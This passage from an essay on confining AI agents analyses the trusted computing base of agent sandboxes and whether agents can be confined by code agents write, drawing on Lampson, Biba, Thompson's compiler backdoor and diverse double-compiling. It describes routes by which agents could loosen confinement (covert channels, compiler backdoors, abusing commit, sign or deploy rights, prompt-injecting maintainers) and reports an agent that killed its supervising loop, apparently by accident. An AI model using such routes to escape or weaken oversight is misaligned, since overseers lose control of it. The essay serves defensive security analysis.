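# Can AI agents be confined by code that AI agents write? The trusted computing base of agent confinement

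## Confinement and the code it depends on

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a shell, a web browser or a compiler, until it finishes a task that a person set in ordinary language. Agents run commands that nobody has read beforehand, so the organisations that deploy them restrict which files an agent can change, which machines it can contact and which credentials it can use. Computer scientists call this confinement. Operating systems, sandboxes, proxies and configuration files enforce it. If this software is faulty, or if someone has altered it, the restrictions may not work. When AI agents write and maintain the software, the confinement of agents comes to depend on work done by agents.

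### Lampson's problem

The term "confinement" comes from Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which imagines a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. Lampson thought known techniques could already stop the service from reading or changing files that the customer had not granted to it, but not from leaking the customer's data. He wanted rules under which no program, however badly it behaved, could pass data to anyone except its caller. A program is now usually called confined if it can neither affect nor send information to anything beyond what its operator has granted it.

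In Lampson's list of possible leaks, the service can remember data and hand it over the next time its owner calls. It can write a file into the owner's directory, send a message, or encode a few bits in the bill. It can also exploit file locks on operating systems that stop programs from opening one file for reading and writing at the same time. The service opens a file to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero, and an accomplice reads the bit by trying to open the same file and seeing whether the attempt fails. With two more files, one for the sender to announce a bit and one for the receiver to acknowledge it, the pair can pass a stream of any length. In the last leak on the list, the service alternates between heavy computation and pauses, and a program running alongside detects the machine slowing down and recovering. This channel is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable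 encoding will carry a message through it reliably as long as the effect on the machine is not zero.

He sorted these routes into storage that the operating system maintains (the files and locks), legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, by which he meant routes that nobody intended to carry information. Later writers extended "covert channel" to include the storage routes, and it now usually means any route by which a program passes information in violation of the security policy. Fixing bugs will not remove all of these channels because, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out, they are typically side effects of trusted software that is working properly. American military guidance of the 1980s accordingly tolerated some leakage and treated channels slower than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings, although a channel running at one bit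 per second can leak a 256-bit cryptographic key in a little over four minutes.

The simplest rule Lampson considered was total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. He rejected it as impractical, since even reading a file involves the operating system. He instead allowed a confined program to call programs that were also confined or that the customer trusted. The exception for trusted programs is needed because nothing confines the operating system, then called the "supervisor", so the customer has to trust it not to leak data or help a confined program leak it. Lampson also required the supervisor to block every storage channel and to make the program's visible behaviour match what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. He doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even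 moderate complexity. This scheme moves the customer's trust from the service to the supervisor, so the customer benefits only if the supervisor is more trustworthy than the service.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Concern about who writes the enforcing code goes back at least a year earlier, to the Anderson report of 1972, which a panel wrote for the US Air Force. The panel asked how one computer could hold secrets at several classification levels while its users wrote and ran their own programs. According to the panel, officials hesitated to certify existing systems because a hostile user could modify the operating system to bypass its controls, and because organisations outside the Air Force's control had developed that operating system.

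The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach other programs, data or devices against a list of what its user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, every access must pass through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The panel inferred from the second requirement that any programs allowed to skip the check become part of the security apparatus, so they must also be tamper-proof and small. The monitor must be small because testing by attack has a limit. Hired "tiger teams" had broken into every system that the panel knew them to have attacked, but the panel observed that even a failed attack would leave the system's security unknown.

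Many real systems are too large to meet that last demand. The US Defense Department's evaluation criteria, the "Orange Book", therefore used a wider term, the trusted computing base (TCB), for all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. (*The Rainbow Books*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, dates the criteria to August 1983 and their adoption as a department standard to December 1985.) In a general-purpose machine, the TCB may include the whole operating system. In practice, a component belongs to the TCB of a guarantee if its failure or corruption could break that guarantee, whether or not anyone designed it as a security component. The Orange Book adds that enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as each user's clearance. The policy file is the equivalent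 of these parameters for agents.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the TCB as a component or assumption that the attacker cannot influence. In most settings, this definition covers the same components as one based on what the guarantee depends on. The two definitions differ when the untrusted agents also maintain the sandbox, because the guarantee still depends on the sandbox but the agents can now influence it.

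Many designs for confinement rest on capabilities, a term that the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University credits to Dennis and Van Horn in 1966. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* likens it to an object reference in a memory-safe programming language. An ordinary file name carries no such right, so the system has to check separately whether the user may open the file. Under capabilities, a program without a reference to a file cannot request it, so an operator confines a program by giving it few references and controlling where it can get more. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects as a myth the belief that capability systems cannot enforce confinement. This confinement depends on programs being unable to create references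 themselves. A capability operating system such as seL4, a small kernel with machine-checked proofs, keeps the real references in memory that programs cannot write. In a memory-safe language, the compiler and runtime stop a program from turning an arbitrary number into a reference. One memory error in that kernel or runtime may let a program write itself a reference to anything on the machine, and the references it was given would then no longer limit it, even though they would look unchanged.

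### The stack beneath a present-day agent

Lampson considered a single supervisor, but a present-day agent runs on a stack of them. Two recent systems show how these layers work together. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for agents that run on a developer's own Linux machine. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent inside a small virtual machine and holds doubtful actions at its boundary until another model or a person approves or rejects them.

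At the lowest layer, the processor separates privileged code from ordinary code and isolates each program's memory, while the firmware controls which software loads first. A flaw in the processor can let one program read another's memory. Corrupt firmware can load an altered kernel, and every check above the kernel then depends on that altered code.

The host kernel comes next, and Sandlock leans on it heavily. Sandlock hands its fixed rules to Landlock, a Linux feature that limits which paths and network ports a process can use, and to seccomp, which filters the requests that a process can make of the kernel. An agent that exploits a bug in the kernel may gain control of the machine, with every other agent's files on it. KAIROS puts a hypervisor in between, so that the agent has a kernel of its own and gains little by breaking it. The agent must then defeat the hypervisor, or one of the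 host programs that serve the virtual machine's files and network traffic. (Confidential virtual machines, which shield a guest's memory from the host, protect in the opposite direction.)

The sandbox runtime turns a policy into rules that the kernel can apply, and handles decisions that cannot be made in advance. Mistakes are easy to make here. For example, a runtime might read a connection's destination address from the agent's memory, approve it and let the kernel proceed. The kernel reads the address again, and another thread of the agent's program may have changed it in the meantime. Even a correct kernel could then open a connection that the runtime never approved. To avoid this, Sandlock copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, using that copy.

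A network proxy can limit what an agent does with a connection it is allowed to make. Wang and Zheng note that an agent with legitimate access to a model provider's address may also reach an attacker's endpoint through the same address, so their proxy can check the method, host and path of each web request. To check encrypted traffic, the operator has to make the agent's environment trust the sandbox's certificate authority. If the proxy fails, or if someone removes the firewall rule that sends traffic through it, data can go to any destination.

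The credential store holds passwords and access tokens and gives each agent the ones it needs. A mistake here can make the rest of the stack irrelevant, because a leaked token works from any machine the service will accept, so an accomplice can use it outside the sandbox.

The orchestrator starts each agent, attaches its directory, supplies its tools and credentials, and routes its requests. It can defeat the layers below without breaking any of them, for example by mounting the wrong directory or running a tool for the agent outside the sandbox. A mistake in a policy file can do the same. In KAIROS, a short file declares the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the parties that may receive it. If a careless line in that file permits too much, the monitor will still apply it.

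The last layer is the build and deployment path, which consists of the source repository, the people or programs that review changes, the compiler, the libraries, the signing keys and the servers that roll out new versions. It is meant to ensure that the running software is the software someone approved, and whoever controls it can replace every other layer. For its middle classes and above, the Orange Book already required documented procedures for generating a new TCB from source after a modification. For the top class, it also required a facility that keeps each installed copy consistent with the master.

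### What the designers assume

Hempel and colleagues state that their trusted computing base consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. They allow everything else, including the agent and its model, to be fully hostile. They then derive three guarantees that hold whatever the agent does and whatever its reasons: every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and no effect that the monitor refuses becomes visible outside.

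The derivation is short because the authors assume most of what it needs. They assume that the channels under the monitor's control are the only ones, that the model provider does not collude with the attacker, and that the host and monitor are correct. They exclude covert channels and escapes from the isolation layer. They cite the requirements of 1972, but they treat the monitor as tamper-proof and "small by the assumptions". It is hard to call the TCB small when it contains a host operating system, the Cloud Hypervisor virtual-machine software, a layered filesystem and the general-purpose web proxy mitmproxy. The authors do not report how many lines of code it has.

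With GPT-4.1 as the agent, KAIROS cut the success rate of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads) from 47.0% to 2.7% on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests. This headline result measures how well the policy and the reviewing model choose which actions to release. It does not bear on the premises above, because AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory and has no machine boundary to defend, so the evaluation used an adapter in place of the boundary. The evidence on whether an agent could get around the monitor is the argument from those premises.

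The authors also disclose that they used language models for coding assistance, but do not specify which code. If some of that code went into the monitor, then the assumption that the monitor is correct already covers code that a model helped write.

Wang and Zheng trust the host kernel, the Sandlock supervisor and the agent runtime around it. They exclude kernel vulnerabilities, side channels and attackers with administrative rights on the machine from their threat model. They tested enforcement in ten cases, such as a write outside the permitted area and a connection to an unlisted host, and Sandlock behaved as the policy required in all ten. This is decent evidence that the rules take effect, but weak evidence about an adversary who tries something the tests didn't cover. They recommend a microVM for hostile programs from different customers on shared machines.

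Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, is the most explicit of the three. Zhang's system, PunkGo, limits what agents may do and keeps a tamper-evident log of their actions. Zhang calls it a kernel, although it is a Rust program that runs on an ordinary operating system. Zhang lists as numbered assumptions that the code correctly implements the design and that the hardware works. Zhang also describes the kernel as "verified", but supports this with proof sketches and adversarial tests, and leaves machine-checked verification to future work. The guarantees do not cover an adversary with root access (full administrative control of the host), who could stop the program and rewrite its log. Such exclusions are normal in security papers, but they become awkward when agents deploy the enforcing software, because deployment tends to require similar access.

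A model can also become part of the TCB by acting as the guard. Christodorescu and colleagues warn against this because an attacker can exploit a monitor that correctly denies access only 99% of the time, and nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. For confinement, KAIROS is consistent with this warning, since its reviewing model can release only what the policy has deferred and can never reverse a refusal. A model that wrote the monitor is in a different position from one that acts as the monitor, because its output is a fixed text that others can read, test and perhaps prove things about before it runs.

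### A coding agent with two limits

For example, a coding agent at an AI company might be allowed to write only to its project directory and connect to only one machine on the network, a package proxy that serves copies of public software libraries. Other agents at the company maintain the sandbox's source code. If the sandbox's design borrows from both Sandlock and KAIROS, these two limits depend on the following components.

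| Component | For writing only to the directory | For reaching only the package proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and firmware | Keep the agent's code out of kernel memory and load the intended kernel | The same |
| Host kernel, plus any hypervisor and its helper programs | Refuse writes to other paths | Refuse connections to other addresses |
| Sandbox runtime | Translates the directory rule correctly | Checks the address that the connection will really use |
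| Filtering proxy and firewall rules | Not needed | Pass only requests for packages |
| Package proxy | Not needed | Does not relay traffic to arbitrary sites |
| Credential store | Issues no token that can change files elsewhere | Issues no token that can publish packages |
| Orchestrator | Mounts the right directory and runs no tool outside the sandbox | Attaches the agent to the right network |
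| Policy files | Name the right directory | Name the right destination |
| Build and deployment path | Delivers the approved version of all the software above | The same |

Published sizes for these components are scarce. Wang and Zheng put Sandlock at about 7,000 lines of Rust, which a determined team could read in full, but that count covers little beyond the sandbox runtime. The Linux kernel underneath has tens of millions of lines in its full source tree, though any one machine uses only part of it. The long-standing requirement that a trusted computing base be small applies to the total size of these components. Neither Wang and Zheng nor Hempel and colleagues count the lines in the hypervisors, proxies or orchestrators that such a design needs, so their papers don't give that total.

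Some gaps would remain even if every component worked. The agent can encode data in the names of the packages it requests. These names are a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense because, like the bill, they have to leave the sandbox. Files in the permitted directory may also run later with someone else's authority. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows a malicious setup guide and installs a hook, a script that version-control software runs automatically at each commit.

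The maintaining agents could work under the same kind of limits, with the sandbox's repository as their one directory. Lampson wrote that a service can injure its customer by leaking the customer's data or by failing to perform as advertised. His rules deal only with leaks, and he knew of no general technical remedy for the second injury short of certifying the program. A maintaining agent's job is to write to the sandbox's source, so even if its own limits hold, a flaw it introduces, by accident or otherwise, may loosen the coding agent's limits at the next deployment. If the maintaining agents run in the same sandbox, the flaw would loosen their limits too.

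There are three views on whether AI agents can be confined by code that AI agents write. No single work weighs them together, and the case for each draws on several sources. The first is that enforcing code does not confine an agent that is able to change it, however good the code is today. The second is that it doesn't matter who wrote the code if a machine-checked proof shows that it meets a precise specification. The third relies less on either point and more on independent layers of protection, arranged so that no single flaw or change can defeat all of them.

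## The view that an agent able to change the enforcing code is not confined by it

According to the first view, whether an agent is confined depends on who can change the enforcing code, not on how good that code is now. A sandbox may block every forbidden write today, but an agent that can replace the sandbox can remove those blocks. Confinement in Lampson's sense has to hold however badly a program behaves, so an agent that could replace the sandbox but chooses not to is well behaved rather than confined.

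The strongest case for this view combines an access-control rule from 1977 with a compiler attack from 1984. Both were devised for human programmers, so applying them to AI agents is an inference.

### From writing code to holding rights

The central step is that if agent A can write component E, and E can grant right R, then A can obtain R. A writes a version of E that differs only in granting R to A, and obtains R when that version runs.

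"Can write" means that A can get its own version of E to run, since a draft that stays in the repository changes nobody's rights. "Can grant" means that the program running in E's place has the authority to give out R without any other check. If the sandbox runtime runs under a developer's ordinary account, an altered runtime can give the agent that developer's files but not the administrator's, while an altered kernel can give it everything on the machine.

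The step can also repeat, because R may itself be the right to write another component. To find an agent's real limits, an operator would start with the rights that the policy grants, add every right that can be granted by components the agent can write, and continue until the set stops growing. For example, suppose an agent is allowed to edit a test script. The build server runs that script under its own account, which can overwrite the sandbox's binary, and the sandbox can open every project directory on the machine. Each arrangement is ordinary, but together they let the agent reach every project.

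The conclusion applies only to E. If A can alter its sandbox but not a separate firewall, the sandbox does not confine A, but A still cannot open connections that the firewall blocks.

### Five rights between an edit and a running sandbox

In the earlier example, other agents maintain the coding agent's sandbox. A change by one of those agents takes effect only after someone commits, reviews and builds it, then signs and deploys the result.

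| Right | What its holder can do alone | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Propose source code with a loosened rule | The reviewer |
| Review | Approve a bad change | Somebody has to write the change |
| Build | Produce a binary that does not match the source | A signer who rebuilds before signing |
| Signing | Make any binary look approved | Somebody has to install it |
| Deployment | Install any binary the machines accept | The signature check, unless the holder can turn it off |

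An agent that holds all five rights can write the sandbox in the full sense, and the derivation applies to it directly. The right to commit is not enough by itself, but some smaller combinations are. An agent that can sign and deploy can bypass the repository, and the right to deploy may be enough by itself if it comes with administrative access. A company can also give rights away without listing them. If the reviewing agent approves whatever passes the tests, the right to commit includes the right to approve. If the build server signs everything it builds, whoever controls the build also controls the signature.

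One objection to using this example is that, in the derivation, the same agent writes the change and gains from it. Here the maintaining agents write the change and the coding agent gains from it, and one agent's power to change the sandbox helps another only if the two share aims or errors.

This objection is fair, and it weakens the conclusion from a certainty to a risk. But the risk exists even if the agents don't conspire, because any agent that finds a flaw a maintaining agent introduced by mistake can exploit it. The coding agent may also be able to influence the maintainers through text they read, such as a bug report or a test log, as in prompt injection. Two copies of one model may have the same goals. And if the maintaining agents run inside the sandbox they maintain, they would themselves benefit from weakening it.

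### Biba's rule

*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote at MITRE under a US Air Force contract, contains a general rule against this kind of change. Military security policy at the time dealt mainly with who could read information, while Biba was concerned with who could modify it. His example was a database of transport routes that everyone could safely read but very few people should be able to change. Many of the programs that read it were unimportant, but logistics planners would depend on it in an emergency.

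Biba gave every program and every file an integrity level, il, according to how much damage its sabotage could do. A program s may modify a file o only if il(o) ≤ il(s), so a less trusted program cannot alter a more trusted file. This rule blocks direct sabotage, but a trusted program could still pick up a malicious subroutine and run it, which Biba called an indirect threat. One of his policies, the low-water mark, therefore also lowers a program's level to that of any less trusted file it reads.

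Together, the two rules prevent information in an untrusted file from reaching a more trusted one, however many programs it passes through. After a program reads file 1, it is no more trusted than file 1, and if it then writes file 2, file 2 can be no more trusted than the program. The same holds when another program reads file 2 and writes file 3.

Under this policy, a maintaining agent that opened an ordinary web page would lose the right to modify the sandbox. That would deal with malicious bug reports, but an agent that could read nothing untrusted would struggle to maintain it. MITRE conceded that the policy had "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could lock itself out of files it needed and recover only by starting again. An agent can easily start again in a new session, but any notes it left for that session would carry the lower level, and reading them would lower the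 new session too.

The rule also leaves open the hardest case, a subsystem that is itself malicious or, more likely, incorrect. Biba assumed that someone had checked each subsystem at the outset, and he left such faults to program verification. He tied a program's level largely to that of its user, so an agent that a senior engineer starts might inherit the engineer's level, and the rule would let it rewrite the sandbox. Holders of the first view must also argue separately that agents rank below the enforcing code, whoever started them. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's model, gives one reason for not relying only on what an agent has read. A program can introduce bad information without having read any, even though it cannot leak a secret it has never read.

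### Thompson's compiler

A company might let agents commit changes but have people read every line before approving them. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained in three stages why reading the source code is not enough.

Stage I is a program that prints a copy of its own source. Thompson and his friends wrote such programs as a game in college. He needed two of their properties: another program can easily write one, and a self-copying program can include any amount of extra material, which it reproduces with the rest of its source.

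Stage II shows how a compiler can contain something that its source does not. The C compiler is written in C. Its source handles \n, the notation for a new line, by returning '\n', and never gives the character's number. The binary that compiles this source already contains the number. Suppose a programmer wants to add \v, for a vertical tab. A line of the same form fails, because the existing binary doesn't recognise \v. The programmer writes the number 11 instead, compiles the source, installs the new binary, and then replaces the 11 with '\v'. The new binary accepts this. The number is no longer in the source, but each binary includes it in the next one it compiles.

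In Stage III, Thompson used this to hide an attack. He made the compiler recognise the source of the Unix login command and miscompile it, so that login accepted either the user's password or one he knew. Because even a glance at the compiler's source would have revealed this change, he added a second pattern that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces of malicious code, using the self-reproducing trick from Stage I. Once this version is compiled and installed as the official compiler, the attacker can delete both pieces from the source. The installed compiler adds them to the new binary whenever anyone recompiles the compiler, so login stays compromised with no trace in any source file. Thompson concluded that inspecting source, however closely, cannot protect people who run code they have no reason to trust. He added that he could have used an assembler, a loader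 or the processor's microcode instead, and that such bugs are harder to find at lower levels.

Accounts differ on what happened when Thompson tried the attack. According to Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson subverted another group at Bell Labs and nobody detected the attack. According to thaliaarchi's personal notes, *Trusting Trust*, someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and accidentally broke the chain of subverted compilers by rebuilding the compiler from assembly code. The notes are second-hand and rely on forum posts, but the detail is specific enough to be plausible. In both accounts, nobody found the attack by reading the compiler's source code.

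So the rights an agent held in the past matter too. Suppose a maintaining agent could write to the build server's compiler for one afternoon. It could leave a compiler that drops the address check whenever it compiles the sandbox runtime. Even if the company then withdrew all the agent's rights and reviewed all the source, the check would still be missing from every new binary. A later change to the sandbox may stop the attack by accident, because the compiler no longer matches the pattern it uses to recognize the runtime. Wheeler calls this fragility, and thinks it helps defenders less than they might hope, since an attacker can plant several narrow patterns and needs only one to keep working.

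### A compiler written by agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler that can build a bootable Linux 6.9 kernel for three families of processor. The compiler is 100,000 lines of Rust, took two weeks to write and cost just under $20,000. The agents worked on a shared repository, each in its own container with no internet access. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, did the work and merged it with the others' changes, with no person actively involved.

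The kernel refuses the coding agent's forbidden writes. If a company built its kernel with this compiler, a tool that agents wrote would translate the kernel's checks into machine code.

Thompson's full attack would not survive in this compiler, because it is written in Rust and compiles C, so it cannot compile itself. Malicious code that existed only in its binary would disappear the next time someone built it with a clean Rust compiler. A lasting flaw would have to be in the 100,000 lines of source, where a reader could in principle find it. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, known for the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. However, the lessons Willison picks out concern design and engineering practice, and searching for hidden behaviour would be a different task.

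The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites that Carlini tried, but such tests are weak evidence about hidden behaviour. To find bugs in the kernel build, Carlini compiled a random selection of most of the files with GCC, the standard open-source compiler, and the rest with the new one. If the kernel failed to work, the fault was in a file that the new compiler had built. This is a good way to find code that breaks the kernel, but it would not reveal that the compiler had removed a permission check, because the kernel would still boot.

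The experiment does not show that anyone depends on such a tool. Carlini presents it as a test of what the model could do, and says the compiler is not yet a drop-in replacement for a real one. It called GCC for part of the x86 boot code, and the demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker. Carlini, who used to test companies' products for vulnerabilities, also expresses unease about programmers deploying software they have never personally verified.

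A minor incident in the same account illustrates the first view more directly. Carlini ran the agents in a shell loop that started a new session whenever one finished. Nobody had meant to give the agents the power to stop this loop, but one agent stopped it by killing every shell process it could reach, apparently by accident.

### What people would keep for themselves

The derivation fails if the agent cannot write E, so the most direct remedy is a core of enforcing code that only people may change. By the same derivation, the core has to contain the sandbox runtime, the policy files and everything that can be used to change them: the compiler's binary, the build server, the signing keys, the deployment accounts and the settings that control who may change the core. If the company leaves one of these out, an agent may be able to use it to change the enforcing code.

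This makes size the main difficulty. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a blog post by a security engineer, recommends trusted components that one person can characterise in a sitting. It builds on Dino Dai Zovi's argument that if AI makes vulnerabilities 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, unnecessary trusted code becomes a correspondingly larger liability. The post is about outside attackers and does not propose a core closed to agents, but its advice also applies to confining agents. Since nobody can characterise Linux in a sitting, a company could let only people decide which outside kernel release to install, or it could adopt something much smaller.

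Agents might still maintain code outside the core. The remedy there is separation of duties, meaning that no single party can both make a change and put it into service. The approver and the signer would hold different keys. Unmitigated Risk describes a comparable arrangement in a certificate authority, a service that vouches for the owners of cryptographic keys. Its parts run separately with their own keys, and the part that issues certificates repeats the checks that another part has reported making. A signing service for the sandbox could likewise look up the approvals itself instead of relying on the build server's report. The certificate authority also records its operations in a log that outside witnesses countersign, so the operator cannot delete an entry later without detection, although the operator still chooses what to submit. Unmitigated Risk describes its author's own product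 and reports no tests of it, so it offers a reasonable design but no evidence that the approach works.

Separate keys help only if their holders are independent. Two copies of one model, each with a key, could make the same mistake or pursue the same aim, so it seems prudent to give at least one key to a person.

One objection is that people also write the controls that apply to them. The engineers who maintain a company's access system can usually give themselves access, so by the same derivation the system doesn't confine them. I think anyone who holds the first view has to accept this, because the derivation doesn't depend on whether A is a person or a program. Companies tolerate the problem because they don't rely on code alone to restrain their engineers, who can lose their jobs or go to prison and would have to persuade colleagues to join in. The subtitle of Thompson's lecture suggests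 that trust in the people who wrote the software may matter more than any claim about the software. The objection shows that an agent can be unconfined without being dangerous, but not that the agent is confined. The company still needs a reason to trust the agent, in place of the restraints that apply to people.

### Rebuilding the binary elsewhere

Even with separate keys, a signed binary may not have come from the approved source. A company can check this with a reproducible build, in which compiling the same source in the stated way always produces the same binary, bit for bit. A second machine that the agents cannot reach repeats the build and compares the results. If an agent has tampered with the first build server, the two binaries will differ.

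Reproducibility takes some work. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) found that, in practice, organisations often fail to record everything they would need to regenerate a binary. Compilers can also embed the time of compilation in their output or use uninitialised memory. Wheeler mentions a report that the output of some versions of a Java compiler varied with the memory addresses it was allocated.

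Outsiders can do the rebuilding. Wheeler expected few users to check compilers themselves and suggested that trusted organisations do it and publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of the binaries and sources that match. A company would have to show these organisations its source but would not have to publish it. He warned against making everyone depend on one central builder, since attackers would then target that builder. Several outsiders who check the company's binaries after they are built are harder to subvert than a single builder.

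None of this catches Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, because they will all reproduce the same corrupted binary.

### Diverse double-compiling

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) closes that gap by using a second compiler. Henry Spencer sketched the idea in a short 1998 posting, and Wheeler developed it, formalised it and tried it out. The compiler under test is an executable, cA, with purported source sA. An earlier "parent" compiler, with source sP, supposedly produced cA. The tester also needs a separate trusted compiler, cT. The test runs as follows.

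1. Rebuild cA in the way its supplier claims to have built it, and check that the result is identical. This is a control, and failure means that the tester has not yet pinned down all the inputs. A corrupted compiler can pass it.
2. Compile the parent's source sP with the trusted compiler cT. Call the result stage 1.
3. Compile sA with stage 1. Call the result stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with cA, bit for bit.

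If they are identical and the assumptions hold, cA corresponds to its source. Many compilers compile themselves, so for them sP and sA are the same file, and the tester compiles it twice.

Stage 1 will look quite different from the supplier's parent compiler because a different compiler produced it, but the two should behave the same way because they come from the same source. Similarly, two correct compilers will turn a program that prints the result of 2+2 into different machine code, but both versions will print 4. A compiler's output is a binary, so stage 1 and the real parent should produce the same bytes when they compile sA. The suspect executable cA cannot interfere with steps 2 and 3 because it never runs in them.

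The result depends on several assumptions:

- The trusted compiler, the machines that run the test, the comparison program and the means of obtaining cA and the sources contain nothing malicious that would affect this test. They may contain malicious code that does not affect it.
- The trusted compiler gives every construct in sP the meaning that sP relies on, including any non-standard extensions.
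- The compiler that sP describes is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same output.
- The tester controls everything else that could change the output, such as compiler options and libraries.

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that, under a formal version of these assumptions, cA corresponds to sA if the binaries are identical. A second proof shows that an honestly built compiler will pass the test. A mismatch therefore means some assumption is false, but the tester still has to find out which one.

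Wheeler also ran the test on real compilers. The small C compiler tcc failed at first, and after much effort he traced the failure to a bug in how tcc handled certain numbers and to its use of uninitialised data. The test also distinguished a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler from the uncorrupted version, and he applied it successfully to GCC. These results convincingly show that the method is practical, though the tcc case suggests that the first failures a company sees will probably be ordinary bugs.

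Passing the test shows only that the binary matches the source. If an agent puts a back door in the source and a reviewer misses it, the binary will still match. Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which malicious code appears in one version of a compiler's source and is gone from the next. The malicious version's binary can infect its successor, so someone who examines only the sources before and after it will find nothing. Wheeler recommends running the test on every release. A maintaining agent that can commit a change and revert it an hour later would have the opportunity for such an attack.

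### Two compilers from one model

DDC relies on the two compilers being different. Wheeler recommends a trusted compiler that shares no ancestor with the one under test. If one model wrote both compilers, they could still share an origin that matters, even if their source code had nothing in common.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that programs written separately by different people to one specification failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. Wheeler accepts that DDC will miss an accidental error that both compilers share, but he considers this rare in mature compilers because they pass large test suites and usually compile themselves. Those reasons apply less well to a compiler that agents wrote in two weeks and that cannot compile itself. Still, two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same self-perpetuating attack by chance, because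 a hidden change that recognises particular programs and perpetuates itself takes deliberate design.

Deliberate attacks are more worrying. Wheeler argues that the defender has the advantage because an attacker doesn't know which compiler the defender will choose, so the attacker would have to corrupt many compilers with exactly the same effect. If one model wrote all the candidates, the model, or someone who had tampered with its training, could try to corrupt them all in the same way. This would still be difficult, because the malicious code would have to go unnoticed by anyone who read the sources. Wheeler's demonstrations predate such models, so they don't show how likely this is. Until someone tests it, I would not count two compilers from one model as independent for DDC.

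Wheeler suggests a fairly easy way around the problem, which is to use a trusted compiler much older than the one under test. The older compiler is unlikely to contain an attack on a program that did not yet exist. Plenty of compilers predate coding agents. The tester would need copies that an attacker could not have altered, preferably from the original media, and could compare copies that different people had kept. In a test of Carlini's compiler, the parent would be the Rust compiler, and the tester would need a second, independent compiler able to build it.

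Agents may also make it cheaper to produce a different compiler to check against. Wheeler proposed writing a new compiler only for checking, which would not need to be fast. Based on Carlini's figures, having agents write one might cost a company tens of thousands of dollars. It would be a much better check if a different company's model, or people, wrote it.

### More changes than people can read

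All these remedies still require someone to read the source, and agents write a lot of it. Carlini's agents ended up with 100,000 lines after two weeks, not counting lines they wrote and later replaced. That is about 7,000 lines a day, roughly the size of all of Sandlock. Reviewers will either delay everything or start approving changes they haven't read. If they approve unread changes, the agents effectively hold the right of review as well.

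This is a serious objection to having people review everything that agents write. It is a weaker objection to having them review only a small core, because a company can control how often the core changes but not how often the rest of its software does. It could allow one change a week and give two people time to read it. This would also delay repairs. If agents elsewhere are finding vulnerabilities quickly, a core that people patch slowly may stay exposed for longer than one that agents are allowed to patch. A company could let agents write the patches and have people read only those that touch the core, but the program that sorts the patches would then have to be in the core as well.

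## The view that a checked proof makes the author irrelevant

With a machine-checked proof, reviewers would read a specification instead of the code that agents write. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must do, and it would be shorter than the code. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of a logic. If the checker works correctly and accepts a proof that the code meets the specification, the code meets it. This argument has no premise about the author, who may be careless, hostile or a language model.

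### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applied the argument to machine code from strangers. A "code consumer", such as an operating system, wants to run a fast routine from an untrusted "code producer". A digital signature would show only who produced the routine. Necula pointed out that even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously, so his method requires a proof instead.

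1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. The policy lists the operations that foreign code may perform, with a condition that must hold before each one, and fixes what must be true when the routine starts and when it returns.
2. The producer runs the finished machine code through a program that turns it into one logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
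3. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the code.
4. The consumer computes the formula again from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves it. If so, it can run the code as often as it likes with no further checks.

The program that computes the formula works backwards from the end of the routine. At a return instruction, the condition is whatever the policy requires on return. At an instruction that loads a value from memory, the condition is that the routine may read that address and that the next instruction's condition holds with the loaded value in place. At a branch, each outcome must imply the condition of the instruction it leads to. For a loop, the producer must supply an invariant, a statement that is true on every pass. Necula's main example is a hand-written routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The loop's invariant is that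 one register holds a well-formed list and another holds an integer. The formula requires that the invariant holds on entry, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the return condition when the loop ends.

If someone alters the code in transit, the formula changes and the old proof usually no longer fits. In the few cases where altered code still passes, it also obeys the policy, so the consumer doesn't need a signature.

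A checked proof removes the code's author from the TCB, along with the compiler, the program that searched for the proof and the network that delivered the code. The consumer still has to trust its own formula generator and proof checker, and to trust that the policy is sound and that the real processor matches the abstract machine Necula reasoned about. He estimated that a simple version of the checker's rules would take a couple of pages of code.

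Since the proof is about machine code, it also limits what Thompson's corrupted compiler can do. The consumer would reject a back door that broke the policy. But Necula's example policy covers only memory and data types, so a routine that returned the wrong total would pass, and so might a login program that accepted a second password.

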